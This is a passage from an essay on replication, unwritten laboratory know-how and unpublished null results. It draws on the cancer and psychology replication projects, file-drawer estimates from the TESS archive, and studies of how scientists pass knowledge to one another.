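The 76 experiments that the laboratories started are more informative about unwritten know-how. Each had a detailed, peer-reviewed protocol, which the journal had invited the original authors to help review, and many laboratories also had the original materials. Only 25 of the experiments ran as planned, whereas most should have if a full written account were enough. Another 18 needed few changes, such as a different concentration of antibody, 12 needed some, and 21 (28% of those started) needed moderate to extreme changes.

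In one of the 21, the replicators injected mice with cancer cells that were supposed to glow, so that the team could follow the disease and start a drug at the right moment. The mice became ill, but no glow appeared. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find new timings, and completed the experiment. Another team had to get at least 80% of its brain tumour cells to switch on an added gene before implanting them in mice. It obtained new cells and new DNA and tried changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%. It gave up because of the cost, without testing the claim that killing blood-vessel cells derived from the tumour makes the tumour shrink.

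The 28% is a rough upper limit on how often these experiments needed substantial know-how that a full protocol did not supply, because Errington and colleagues also list explanations unrelated to skill. The original procedure may never have worked as the original team believed, or an unidentified factor may have affected it. The replicators may have departed from the protocol without noticing, or someone may have accidentally left out a key step. Visiting the original laboratory might reveal an omitted step, but it would not make a false result replicable.

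*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the 11 papers whose replications the project did not finish. For four of them, laboratories began work but stopped before obtaining any experimental outcome. The report attributes the incomplete experiments to a mix of mundane technical trouble and unexpected problems with the methods.

Many of the 50 completed experiments gave weaker evidence than the originals or contradicted them. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* compares 158 effects from these experiments with the published ones, using seven methods because researchers have not agreed on a single test of success.

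The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated biomedical experiments from Brazilian laboratories, also had difficulty defining success. According to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with its coordinators, the first preprint put the replication rate between 15% and 45%, depending on which of five criteria the team applied. The initiative had asked which methods Brazilian laboratories could carry out before choosing three: a chemical test on cultured cells, a measurement of gene activity, and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Laboratories that volunteer for a technique probably know how to perform it, so a general lack of skill seems an unlikely explanation for rates this low. Replications could still have failed because the original papers left out a detail that mattered, but the replication rate alone can't distinguish this from a false original result.

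### The experimenter's regress

Collins named this problem the experimenter's regress. Scientists need a competent experiment to find out whether an effect exists, but they normally judge an experiment's competence by whether it gives the right result. When the right result is in dispute, they can't settle either question without first settling the other. Scientists building TEA lasers avoided the regress because everyone agreed on what a working laser does. Physicists in the 1970s had no such agreement about Joseph Weber's reported detections of gravitational waves, so when others detected nothing, either Weber was wrong or their detectors were poor.

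The Mozart effect is an example from psychology. In 1993 Rauscher, Shaw and Ky reported in *Nature* that students did better on spatial reasoning tasks after listening to a Mozart sonata for ten minutes than after silence or a relaxation tape. The difference equalled eight or nine IQ points and lasted about a quarter of an hour. Other laboratories then failed to find the effect. Rauscher and Shaw replied in 1998 that some of these laboratories had used the wrong tasks or procedure, and set out the components they considered essential. Steele, Bass and Crook followed that advice and reported in 1999 that they still found no effect.

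A defender could always name another missing component, and the pooled data do not fully settle the matter. In 2010 Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann combined nearly 40 studies with about 3,000 participants. Compared with no music, Mozart raised scores by 0.37 of a standard deviation and other music raised them by 0.38, which suggests that little, if any, of the effect is specific to Mozart. But studies by Rauscher and colleagues showed noticeably larger effects than studies by others. The difference could reflect the original team's skill, or bias in how that team ran or reported its experiments.

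Errington and colleagues saw the same reasoning among their reviewers. One replication tested a cancer drug on Ewing's sarcoma cells, but the team could not get all of the original cell lines. Reviewers of the plan did not object to substitutes. When the replication found no statistically significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cells might be the reason and wanted the result labelled inconclusive. They may have been right about the cells, but if the substitution was serious enough to invalidate the experiment, reviewers should have objected before anyone knew the outcome.

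Experimenters can partly escape the regress by having the original team, or other experts, specify in advance what counts as a competent experiment. They can then compare laboratories that get this help with laboratories that don't. If missing expertise explains the failures, the effect should be larger where the experts helped.

### Laboratories with and without the authors' advice

*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, directly tested whether contact with the original team matters. The organisers wanted a finding that had strong support but might depend on unwritten know-how. They chose a 1994 experiment from terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against the thought of death by clinging to their culture's values. In that experiment, American participants who reflected on their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American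 essay over the writer of an anti-American one.

One replication project tested an effect of thinking about death in 21 American laboratories, which it divided at random into two groups. One group had to design the replication from the published method and could not consult experts. The other followed a procedure that included revisions and informal tips from long exchanges with several of the original authors. Neither group found the effect, so their results did not differ. The published analysis covers 1,550 people in 17 laboratories. *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies* (Lakens, 2022) reports that people who had thought about death differed from the others by 0.07 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

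Klein and colleagues call this the worst possible outcome for their purpose, since advice cannot strengthen an effect that doesn't exist. They are right that the experiment shows little about expertise in general. But half of the laboratories had advice from people who knew how to run the study and still found no effect, which counts against the more specific excuse that replicators of this study would have succeeded if they had asked for such advice.

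The dispute continued on other grounds. One original author had said beforehand that they would not run the study around the time of Donald Trump's election, and data collection ran from September 2016 to May 2017. Three critics, including an author of the 1994 experiment, then argued that the organisers had broken their own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. The critics found a significant effect when they used only the larger laboratories. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules for whom to include, and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect. The critics' result therefore depends on a particular choice of data, though the reanalysis cannot address the objection about the election.

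Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, report that 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 people and replicated a different finding from the same area of research, about how readily death-related thoughts come to mind. This makes it harder to blame the earlier failure on outside laboratories being generally unable to run such studies.

### Ten replications revised to meet the authors' objections

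Many Labs 5 tested expert advice on more than one finding. It grew out of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which tried to repeat 100 studies and in 2015 reported success for 36 of the 97 that had originally found an effect. In 11 cases the original authors had raised concerns about the design that the replicators did not resolve before collecting data, and only one of these replications succeeded. Critics said the unresolved concerns were a likely reason for the failures. These concerns were predictions because the original authors raised them in advance, unlike the reviewers of the sarcoma study.

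In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) ran ten of the 11 in two versions. One used the 2015 protocol. For the other, they revised the protocol to meet the original researchers' concerns and submitted it to formal peer review, in many cases by those same researchers. Some revisions were substantial. One 2015 replication had used online workers, and the revised version used students at elite universities, as the original study had. Another study, on how people respond to affirmative action, now began with a video explaining the subject in case participants were unfamiliar with it. In a study of young children's visual attention, the researchers replaced pictures of caterpillars with pictures of frogs and used a larger screen.

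In all, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The median sample size was 76 in the original studies and about 1,280 in the new ones, with both versions combined. The researchers measured effects as correlations (*r*), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median effect was .37 in the original studies and .11 in the 2015 replications. In the new data, it was .04 with the old protocols and .05 with the revised ones.

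The main analysis estimated the average benefit of revision at .002 (95% confidence interval −.04 to .04), and a second method estimated it at .014 (−.02 to .05). Even a gain of .05 would close only about 15% of the gap between .04 and .37. The data therefore rule out that the experts' objections explained most of the shortfall in these ten studies. Psychologists who bet on the outcomes had also expected little benefit from revision. Their bets implied an average 29% chance of success for the old protocols and 30% for the revised ones.

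The average may hide benefits in individual studies. Two of the ten effects were statistically significant with the revised protocol, and none with the old one. The best evidence for expert advice comes from a study of whether people become more willing to reconcile after a conflict once their psychological needs have been met. The revised version replaced a story about a colleague who takes leave for a honeymoon with one about a student whose roommate asks them to move out. The team had developed the new story in a pilot study with students. The effect rose from .02 to .09, a significant difference, though the effect in the original study was .27.

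But in a study of racial attitudes, the revised protocol did significantly worse than the old one. The old protocol, run in Italy in Italian, gave an effect of .05. The revised one, run in the United States in English like the original study, gave an effect of −.16, in the opposite direction to the published finding. With ten comparisons, one or both of these differences could be chance. If both are real, details of the procedure matter, but the experts could not tell which changes would help.

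Ebersole and colleagues warn against concluding that expertise is irrelevant. The 2015 replicators were already competent, had the original materials and had taken some advice, so the project compared good replication attempts with better-informed ones. If the original findings were false, greater skill would not have helped to replicate them.

Another limit, which matters more for tacit knowledge, is that peer review passes on only what reviewers can put into words. Collins's Glasgow physicists learned by standing next to a Russian experimenter, and nobody did the equivalent here. Someone could still claim that the original psychologists handled participants in a way they could not describe. This is hard to believe of an online questionnaire, where participants never meet the experimenter, but more plausible for a laboratory study with live interaction.

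Lakens thinks the strongest evidence that psychology has a replication problem comes from projects in which the original authors help design the replication. One of his examples is the action-sentence compatibility effect, in which people supposedly respond faster when they move their hand in the direction that a sentence describes. Lakens had built on this finding as a doctoral student and joined the replication. Before it began, the team, including the original authors, agreed that a difference under 50 milliseconds would be negligible and inconsistent with the theory. They tested 903 native English speakers and 375 non-native speakers, compared with 44 to 72 people in each of the three original experiments. The typical differences were close to zero, and all fell within the range the team had called negligible.

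Agreeing on a threshold limits the regress in a way that advice alone does not. The original authors can still revise their theory or propose that some unknown condition has changed, but they can no longer say that the replicators ran the wrong experiment without admitting that they did not know the right one either. In that case, they could not use whatever skill produced the first result on demand, and it gives them little advantage over a reader of their papers.

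### Where the need for unwritten know-how shows up

Replication projects in experimental psychology have found little measurable need for contact with the original team. When a finding is solid, other researchers can usually reproduce it from shared materials. The first Many Labs project replicated 10 of 13 findings, according to Ebersole and colleagues, and a later project replicated 13 of 21 from *Science* and *Nature*. When a finding has failed to replicate, help from the original authors has so far not changed the result, at least on average. This evidence is limited, because most of the effects in the controlled tests were close to zero with or without help. A better test would start with an effect that some laboratories can produce reliably and others can't.

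The cancer biology project does show a large need for unpublished information. Most of what Errington and colleagues had to ask for could have been written down, and they obtained much of it by email. They also needed physical materials, which text cannot replace. Laboratories still ran into trouble after they had a reviewed protocol, and some unknown part of that trouble may have come from lacking skill that is hard to put in writing. The project could not isolate that part because it did not assign author contact at random. Authors who replied fully may also have had more reliable results or better records, so comparing experiments that received help with those that did not would not show how much the help mattered.

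An experiment could separate the two by giving several laboratories the same batch of cells and the same full protocol for a procedure known to work. Half of the laboratories, chosen at random, would also spend a week with the people who developed the procedure. Any difference between the halves would measure what a visit adds to a complete text. The laser and sapphire studies had no such comparison.

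The cancer project has added much of the missing detail to the written record. It published reviewed protocols for 87 experiments and posted its data, raw images and records of cell and animal care online. The public account of the glowing tumours includes the first attempt, in which nothing glowed, and the pilot study that found the new timings.

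## Counts of studies that were never published

The cancer replication project can account for all 193 of its experiments, including the 143 it did not complete, because its organisers listed them before anyone had a result. Most fields keep no such list. Readers can count the null results in a journal, but the count means little unless they also know how many studies people ran.

### Lists made before the results came in

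Without a list of unpublished studies, researchers have looked for indirect signs of them. One method compares small published studies with large ones. Chance affects the results of small studies more, so some should show large effects and others none. If the ones showing no effect are missing, they probably went unpublished. This works only if the studies measured comparable things. Another method compares journal articles with dissertations and conference papers, but those may be weaker studies, which could explain why they never reached a journal.

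A safer method is to start from a list made for another purpose. Grant programmes have records of the studies they paid for. Ethics committees keep the plans of the studies on people that they approved, and similar committees keep protocols for animal experiments. Trial registries hold entries for clinical trials, which investigators should file before they enrol patients. For a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the data exist and decides then whether to publish the study. Years later, someone can go back to any of these records and ask what became of each study.

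### Rosenthal's file-drawer calculation

Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, asked how many unseen null studies it would take to cancel a published finding, which can be answered without a list of the unpublished studies. In the extreme case he described, journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% sit in file drawers.

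The calculation expresses each study's result as a Z score, the number of standard errors by which it differs from zero. To combine *k* studies, add up their Z scores and divide by the square root of *k*. A combined score above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test. Now add *N* hidden studies whose Z scores average zero. They leave the sum unchanged but raise the divisor to the square root of *k* + *N*. Setting the combined score to 1.645 and solving for *N* gives:

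*N* = (sum of Z scores)² ÷ 1.645² − *k*

If ten published studies each have a Z score of 2, the scores sum to 20. Squaring that sum gives 400, dividing by 2.706 gives 148, and subtracting the ten published studies leaves an *N* of 138. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) reports Rosenthal's rule of thumb that a finding is fairly safe if *N* exceeds 5*k* + 10. For ten studies that threshold is 60, so the finding passes easily.

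The formula is wrong to assume that the hidden studies average zero, because they are hidden for missing significance and so are not a fair sample. If a treatment does nothing, the Z scores of all the studies average zero, but once the top 5% are published, the rest average about −0.11. Each hidden study therefore pulls the sum down slightly. Iyengar and Greenhouse corrected the formula for this in 1988. With their correction, 59 hidden studies are enough to cancel the ten published ones, which puts the finding just under Rosenthal's threshold.

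Studies that reach significance by chance have an average Z score of about 2.06. The example's ten published studies with scores of 2 are therefore about what we would expect from 200 studies of a useless treatment, 190 of them unpublished, yet the finding would still count as safe under the original rule. The formula can also err in the other direction. If the unpublished studies found small but real effects, it would take more of them to cancel the published result.

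People have still relied on the number. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* describes its use in parapsychology, where Storm and colleagues calculated that 2,414 unpublished studies would be needed to eliminate the overall result of one set of telepathy experiments. They argued that such a small field could not have that many unpublished studies. Scargle's objection, described above, was that unpublished studies need not average zero. Even a corrected formula estimates only how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a finding, but researchers need a list of studies to find out how many exist.

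### What became of 221 survey experiments

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, counted unpublished studies using the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers compete to run an experiment inside a survey of American adults. Typically, some respondents see one version of a question or picture and the rest see another. Reviewers vet each proposal, the programme requires a large enough sample, and one survey firm ran nearly all the studies. A null result from TESS is therefore unlikely to come from a botched or undersized study.

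The archive held 249 studies from 2002 to 2012. The team searched for the resulting papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which it found none. It excluded seven studies that had become book chapters and 21 whose fate or result it could not establish. It sorted the other 221 by how the researchers described their own findings. Results counted as strong if they supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

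| What happened to the study | Null (48 studies) | Mixed (82) | Strong (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up but not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published in a journal | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Strong results were about three times as likely as null ones to reach a journal. Nearly all of that gap arose before any editor saw a manuscript. Among studies that were written up, journals published 10 of the 17 with null results (59%) and 56 of the 87 with strong ones (64%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

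The team also had 26 detailed emails from researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen believed a null result had no chance of publication, though some found theirs interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with data from smaller convenience samples, so the literature contains only the weaker study in each case.

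These rates are much less lopsided than the invented ones in the opening section, where researchers published 80% of successes and 5% of failures, but they still make null results look rarer than they were. Excluding studies with mixed results, 35% of the TESS studies were null, compared with 15% of those published in a journal.

Published papers left things out too. In slides from 2014, Franco and colleagues compared the questionnaires with the articles that resulted. The questionnaires measured 8.7 outcomes on average and the articles reported 5.5, so more than a third of the outcomes went unreported. The questionnaires also had an average of 3.1 experimental conditions, of which the articles described 2.6.

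Franco and colleagues think the problem is probably worse in social science as a whole than in TESS, because people who have competed for expensive data have more reason to write them up. But TESS keeps its archive online, and the team recovered some of the missing results from it. Someone could use the archive to fill this gap in the journals for a model trained on text.

### A smaller drawer, perhaps

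Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed the next group of TESS applicants, from late 2012 to early 2018, and received answers about 544 of 794 proposals. Of the 107 studies that TESS had funded, 46 had not found a significant result for their main hypothesis. Researchers had left 28% of these unwritten and published 46%, compared with 8% unwritten and 75% published among the 61 studies with significant results. The 2025 version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, concludes that the tendency to leave null results unwritten had substantially decreased.

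The fall from 65% to 28% may overstate how much researchers' habits changed in a decade, because the categories changed too. The second survey had no "mixed" group, so some studies that Franco and colleagues would have called mixed now counted as not significant, and researchers had usually written up their mixed results. If the first cohort had been divided in the second way, with the same 43% of studies counted as not significant, about 39% of those studies would have gone unwritten, assuming the reclassified studies were typical of the mixed group. The fair comparison may be closer to 39% against 28%, and with only 46 studies in the later group, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

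The survey also covered 437 proposals that TESS had turned down. Applicants dropped 113 of them without collecting any data, so those proposals left no unpublished results. They pursued the other 324, mostly with cheaper samples, and had analysed data for 268 by the time of the survey. Of the 97 analysed studies without a significant result, 41% were not written up.

### Authors or editors

In the second cohort, journals accepted 81% of the null results that funded researchers submitted and 82% of the significant ones. Moniz and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from researchers, who misjudge what journals will take. This slightly overstates what the acceptance rates show. Researchers presumably submit the null results they think a journal will want, perhaps because they contradict a well-known claim. We can therefore infer little from these rates about how editors would treat the null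 results that were never submitted.

Authors have reason to be pessimistic about publishing null results, because few appear in journals. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 articles from more than 150 political science journals. Among articles that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in the abstract, compared with 9% of published studies in the first TESS cohort that were null. Part of the difference may come from the type of research, since Briggs and colleagues found that null results were more accepted in randomised experiments and preregistered studies. The abstract of a mostly null study may also mention the one thing that worked. The count covers only what journals printed, so it can't show whether researchers never submitted the missing null results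 or editors rejected them.

### Trials, animals and registered plans

Medicine has had lists of studies, published or not, for longer than social science has. Franco and colleagues summarise earlier work that tracked whether clinical studies and conference abstracts were published. It found that editors showed little or no bias against null results, and that studies usually went unpublished because investigators thought a negative result was uninteresting. A study of one university checked everything its ethics committee had approved over two years and found that researchers never submitted for publication most of the work they had carried out.

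*Reporting all results efficiently* cites a broader assessment that 50 to 80% of projects funded by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health lead to no publication. The range is wide. The figure suggests that a lot of medical research goes unreported, but because it does not separate projects by result, it does not show that failures go unreported more often than successes.

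Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, cite a finding that fewer than 2% of articles on animal models of stroke report null results. They consider this hard to reconcile with honest reporting of every experiment, and it is, unless nearly every experiment finds an effect. But this figure, too, counts only published articles. Animal-use protocols would supply the missing total, because a laboratory must describe its planned experiments, and usually the number of animals, before it may begin.

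Registries now make a similar count possible outside medicine. Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, sampled 169 studies that researchers had registered by November 2017 on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans and data. At least four years later, the researchers had shared 104 of them, or 61.5%. When asked about the rest, they mostly gave practical reasons, such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejection by journals. An AI model that assumed every unpublished study had failed would therefore often be wrong.

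The file drawer problem also varies in size across areas of research. *Characterizing the File Drawer* used registries, funders and research groups to trace studies of programmes for parents that had not been written up, and found that researchers still wrote up non-significant results for test scores at high rates. Curry and colleagues also mention critics who think the problem is overstated, including Fanelli, who warns against assuming that every field has it.

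### When journals decide before the results

Registered reports show what a literature looks like when the results cannot affect the decision to publish. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing articles. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

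Unpublished null results probably don't explain the whole difference. If the true rate of success were 44% and researchers published every positive result, they would have to publish only about 3% of their null results to reach 96% in print. Researchers in the TESS cohorts published far more of their null results than that. If null results reached print a third as often as positive ones, as in the first TESS cohort, a true rate of 44% would look like 70%.

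If TESS is representative of psychology, something else must account for the rest. Researchers may try several analyses and report the one that worked, which turns a null result into a positive one instead of hiding it. Scheel and colleagues name such false positives, along with publication bias, as a plausible cause. The two groups of articles may also test different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers might choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to replicate an earlier study, and either would lower the success rate of registered reports even if there were no misconduct in the ordinary articles.

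Publishing the missing null studies would only partly repair the record. If a published positive result came from picking the best of five analyses, correcting it would require publishing the other four.

### What researchers say they do with null results

*The state of null results*, a white paper by three staff at the publisher Springer Nature (Emery, O'Donnell and Dhand, 2025), draws on 11,069 survey responses from researchers in 166 countries. Of the respondents, 98% saw some value in null results and 85% thought it important to share them. Among those who had produced null results, 68% had shared some in some form, but only 30% had submitted any to a journal. Only 15% of all respondents knew of a journal that encouraged such papers.

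The people who answered a survey about null results probably care about such results more than most researchers do, as the white paper acknowledges. The survey also counts researchers, whereas the TESS cohorts count studies. A researcher who has had ten null results and submitted one is included in the 30%, so the share of null studies that reach a journal could be much lower.

Of the 1,228 respondents who had their most recent null-result paper accepted by a journal, 72% reported some benefit and 20% reported some harm or worry, mostly about reputation or career. One American materials scientist had shown that a line of work on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives, and research in the area largely stopped. Citation counts are a poor way to reward this kind of success, because the paper had many readers but hardly anyone was still writing papers that would cite it.

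Curry and colleagues reached their consensus through a workshop that a US neuroscience institute held in May 2024, with about 50 invited researchers, editors, funders and others. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on preventing publication bias are likely to agree that it needs preventing, so their agreement is weak evidence. The paper's check of journal policies is more useful. Of 215 neuroscience journals, 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies, and only 14 appeared to accept them without extra conditions, such as stronger evidence than a positive study would need. The group wants funders, universities and journals to judge research by its question and methods, and it warns that AI models trained on an incomplete literature could worsen the distortion.

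### Failed attempts that no list contains

Every count so far is of finished studies, and most of what goes wrong in a laboratory never becomes a finished study. A registry of experiments would have listed the Glasgow sapphire project once, and would now show it as a published success, with no mention of the twenty suspensions that failed. An animal protocol can likewise cover many experiments, and a follow-up that requires only one paper will count the protocol as published even if most of the experiments failed.

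TESS is a poor guide to laboratory work because a survey experiment leaves little room for repeated failed attempts. The researchers design it once, and a firm runs it once and returns the data. This makes the programme's studies unusually easy to count, but the numbers are hard to apply to chemistry or cell biology. In those fields, a finished study may follow dozens of abandoned attempts, and a list of studies doesn't show how many there were for each finished one.

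The same distinction may explain why only 53% of respondents to the Springer Nature survey said they had ever produced a null result, which the white paper defines as an outcome that does not confirm the hypothesis. Many of the others probably thought only of completed studies and left out the ordinary failures that they fixed or gave up on, because it is hard to believe that nearly half of published researchers have never had an experiment fail.

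Researchers can have good reasons for leaving such attempts unreported. Curry and colleagues note that experiments can go wrong in many ways, and that investigators may justifiably lose confidence in an idea before checking a negative result as carefully as they would a positive one. The attempt may have failed because the idea was wrong or because a reagent was old. Publishing it as a null result would claim too much, but a log entry that records the conditions could still be useful. Ding (2026) similarly argues in *Scaling Science* for keeping exploratory trials and unexplained observations, since later evidence may show what they meant, but he does not estimate how many there are.

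Unpublished studies are even harder to count in machine learning. A training run usually needs no ethics approval or grant of its own, and researchers rarely enter one in a public registry, so the kinds of lists used to count studies in medicine and social science mostly miss it. The closest equivalent is a laboratory's own log of its runs, which is normally private. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) is about AI systems that do research, but it gives estimates only for drug discovery, psychology and cancer biology. Those estimates are also not counts of unpublished studies. They are the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. A field could have a gap that large even if its researchers published every study, provided they analysed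 the results badly.

So the counts are most reliable for finished studies in fields that keep lists of them, and they don't cover laboratory know-how. In the Springer Nature survey, an American professor of medicine described learning that a widely used method did not show what people thought it showed, and that antibodies from several major suppliers were close to useless. The professor only ever saw this in print years later, mentioned briefly in two articles. Knowing it earlier would have saved more than two years of research.

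## How know-how and news of failures pass between researchers

A warning from a better-informed colleague could have saved the professor in the Springer Nature survey those two years. Unpublished knowledge gives human researchers an advantage over text-trained models only when it reaches the people who could use it. Historians, economists and sociologists have measured parts of this exchange. They have mostly tracked methods, citations and favours, because news of failures leaves few traces to count.

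### A method of calculation that was in print and still needed teachers

Personal contact should matter least in theoretical physics, where the work is already on paper. In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser (2005) traced how physicists learned one way of calculating. To predict how two electrons scatter, a physicist adds up the ways they can exchange photons, the particles that carry the electric force. Each extra photon shrinks a contribution by a factor of about 137, so a few terms are enough, but a single term could fill several lines of algebra. In the 1930s, a student who attempted only the first round of corrections got hundreds of terms. Richard Feynman drew a small diagram for each possibility, with straight lines for electrons and wavy ones for photons, and used rules to turn each diagram into its term. Calculating the exchange of two photons between two electrons takes nine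 diagrams.

Hardly anyone could follow Feynman when he presented his diagram method to a private meeting of theorists in 1948. Freeman Dyson, who had spent months talking with Feynman, published step-by-step instructions before Feynman's papers appeared. Dyson also taught the method to a group of young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who spent much of that autumn sharing one office and then took jobs elsewhere.

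Kaiser found 114 authors who used Feynman diagrams in the main American physics journal between 1949 and 1954. The Princeton group and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the articles, and all but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. At the University of Pennsylvania, where nobody from this network worked, a graduate student who wanted to use the diagrams was advised to change topic or leave. Soviet physicists were slow to adopt the diagrams until face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s.

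These counts would look much the same if people had heard from friends that the diagrams were useful and then learned the technique from Dyson's articles. They cover only physicists who succeeded, so they don't show how many tried to learn from the text alone and gave up. People who got stuck provide better evidence that the text was not enough. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs exchanged increasingly detailed letters because each kept getting a different answer to what should have been the same calculation.

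By the mid-1950s, a textbook had tables for translating each part of a diagram into mathematics. A model trained on today's literature therefore has far more to learn from than the Pennsylvania student did. Dyson's colleagues also had good reason to teach their method, because it worked, whereas researchers have less reason to visit other departments to explain what didn't work.

### What rival engineers tell each other

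Engineers sometimes share know-how even with competing companies. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap instead of ore. Ten of the firms routinely traded secret know-how about their processes, sometimes with direct competitors, and some had trained a competitor's workers for free. Von Hippel had included the eleventh because others in the industry named it as an exception.

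A simple model shows why rival firms can both gain from trading secrets. Suppose each of two firms has one secret, which earns it *R* even if the other firm knows it, plus *D* for as long as the other firm doesn't. If neither shares, each earns *R* + *D*. If they trade, each loses *D* but gains the use of a second secret, so it earns 2*R*. Trading is better for both when *R* is larger than *D*, which is likely for small improvements that a competent engineer could work out anyway. A firm that gets the other's secret without sharing its own earns even more, 2*R* + *D*, so trading depends on people expecting to need each other again.

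The model also predicts when people will stop sharing know-how. Aerospace engineers said they shared most of it freely, stopped while firms were competing for an important government contract, and resumed after the award. The TEA laser laboratories preferred to help those who could help them in return, which seems to follow similar logic.

Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers at minimills and specialty steel firms, and 61% rated colleagues at other firms as an important source of technical information. In the previous year, 85% had received at least one request for help from another firm and 19% had received ten or more. Only 2% of those who received requests had never helped. Managers may overstate how much they help, and the survey covered only the steel industry, but helping other firms was clearly common there.

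Academic scientists also refuse one another's requests for information, data and materials. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) describes a survey of 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published result, 47% had been refused at least once in three years. The share of requests refused may be much lower, because someone who made ten requests, each with a 6% chance of refusal, would have a 46% chance of at least one refusal. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdocs, 23% reported being refused a request about published research and 21% a request about unpublished research. Only 8% said they had refused a request about their own published work.

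Most academics show people some results before publication. Sing Chawla's 2018 Physics World article, *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, reports on a survey of more than 7,000 researchers in which over two-thirds had done so at least once, mostly to get feedback. The rate was around 75% in biology, mathematics and social science, but only about 40% in computer science, according to Physics World. Thursby and colleagues, who ran the survey, also found in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* that some researchers hold back crucial results when they present in public. The survey asked about results that later appeared in print, so listeners learned of them some months early. It provides little evidence of how often people discuss work that they never publish.

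### What co-authors lose when a leading scientist dies

If private conversation is valuable, scientists should do worse when they lose someone who was worth talking to. Scientists choose their collaborators, so comparing those with eminent co-authors to those without would prove little. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, therefore studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They followed 5,267 pairs, each made up of a dead scientist and a surviving co-author, and compared the survivors with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had lived.

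The surviving co-authors' output, counted in publications weighted by how often other papers cite the journal, fell by 8.2%. The drop took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output did not recover. Output fell by 12.2% for survivors whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's. There was no net loss for those whose names had appeared with the star's only in the middle of an author list, and who may hardly have spoken to the star. Co-authors of scientists with ties to grant panels did not lose more output than others, which counts against the idea that the survivors had mainly lost a patron.

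Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the survivors had lost a source of ideas. If so, the 8% roughly measures how much a typical co-author benefited from continued contact with one eminent person, when they could still read everything and talk to everyone else. News of failed attempts can account for only part of that benefit, since the star also supplied new ideas and criticism. But the figure leaves out the value of past conversations, because the survivors kept what they had already learned.

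Survivors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. This suggests that corridor conversations were not essential, although Azoulay and colleagues note that a university may compensate the colleagues who remain. A study of scientists who changed jobs points in a similar direction. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2011) examined citations to papers that leading life scientists had published before moving. Those citations rose markedly among scientists at the new location, while the departures of 9,483 elite scientists barely affected them at the old one. Anyone could already read the papers, so the newcomer had changed what people paid attention to.

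Brief exposure to a manuscript's ideas sometimes affects whom researchers later cite. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) compares researchers who clicked to decline an invitation to review a manuscript with those whose invitations the system declined automatically. Both groups had cited the manuscript's corresponding author equally often before the invitation, but their citations diverged afterwards. Neither group had access to the full manuscript, and the study attributes the change to exposure to its core ideas. Part of the apparent benefit of knowing the right people may therefore come from hearing that a paper exists, which is unnecessary for a model that already has the paper's text.

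Researchers find most papers through text. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) reports how researchers first learned of 12,149 works they cited. They found 64% through a database search, 25% in another paper's reference list and 10% through a colleague's recommendation, with some overlap. They knew the cited author personally in 14% of cases. They tended to know works with these personal connections better and to be influenced more by them, but people presumably also pay more attention to a paper because a friend wrote it.

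### Papers that specialists ignore

Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning primary source knowledge*, argue that an outsider can read all the papers in a field and still not know which ones specialists ignore. Their main example is a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber and a co-author, which linked gamma-ray bursts to pulses in gravitational-wave detectors. Most specialists had stopped believing Weber's claimed detections around 1975. When Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s, he found nobody who had read the paper, although its claims would have deserved a Nobel Prize if right.

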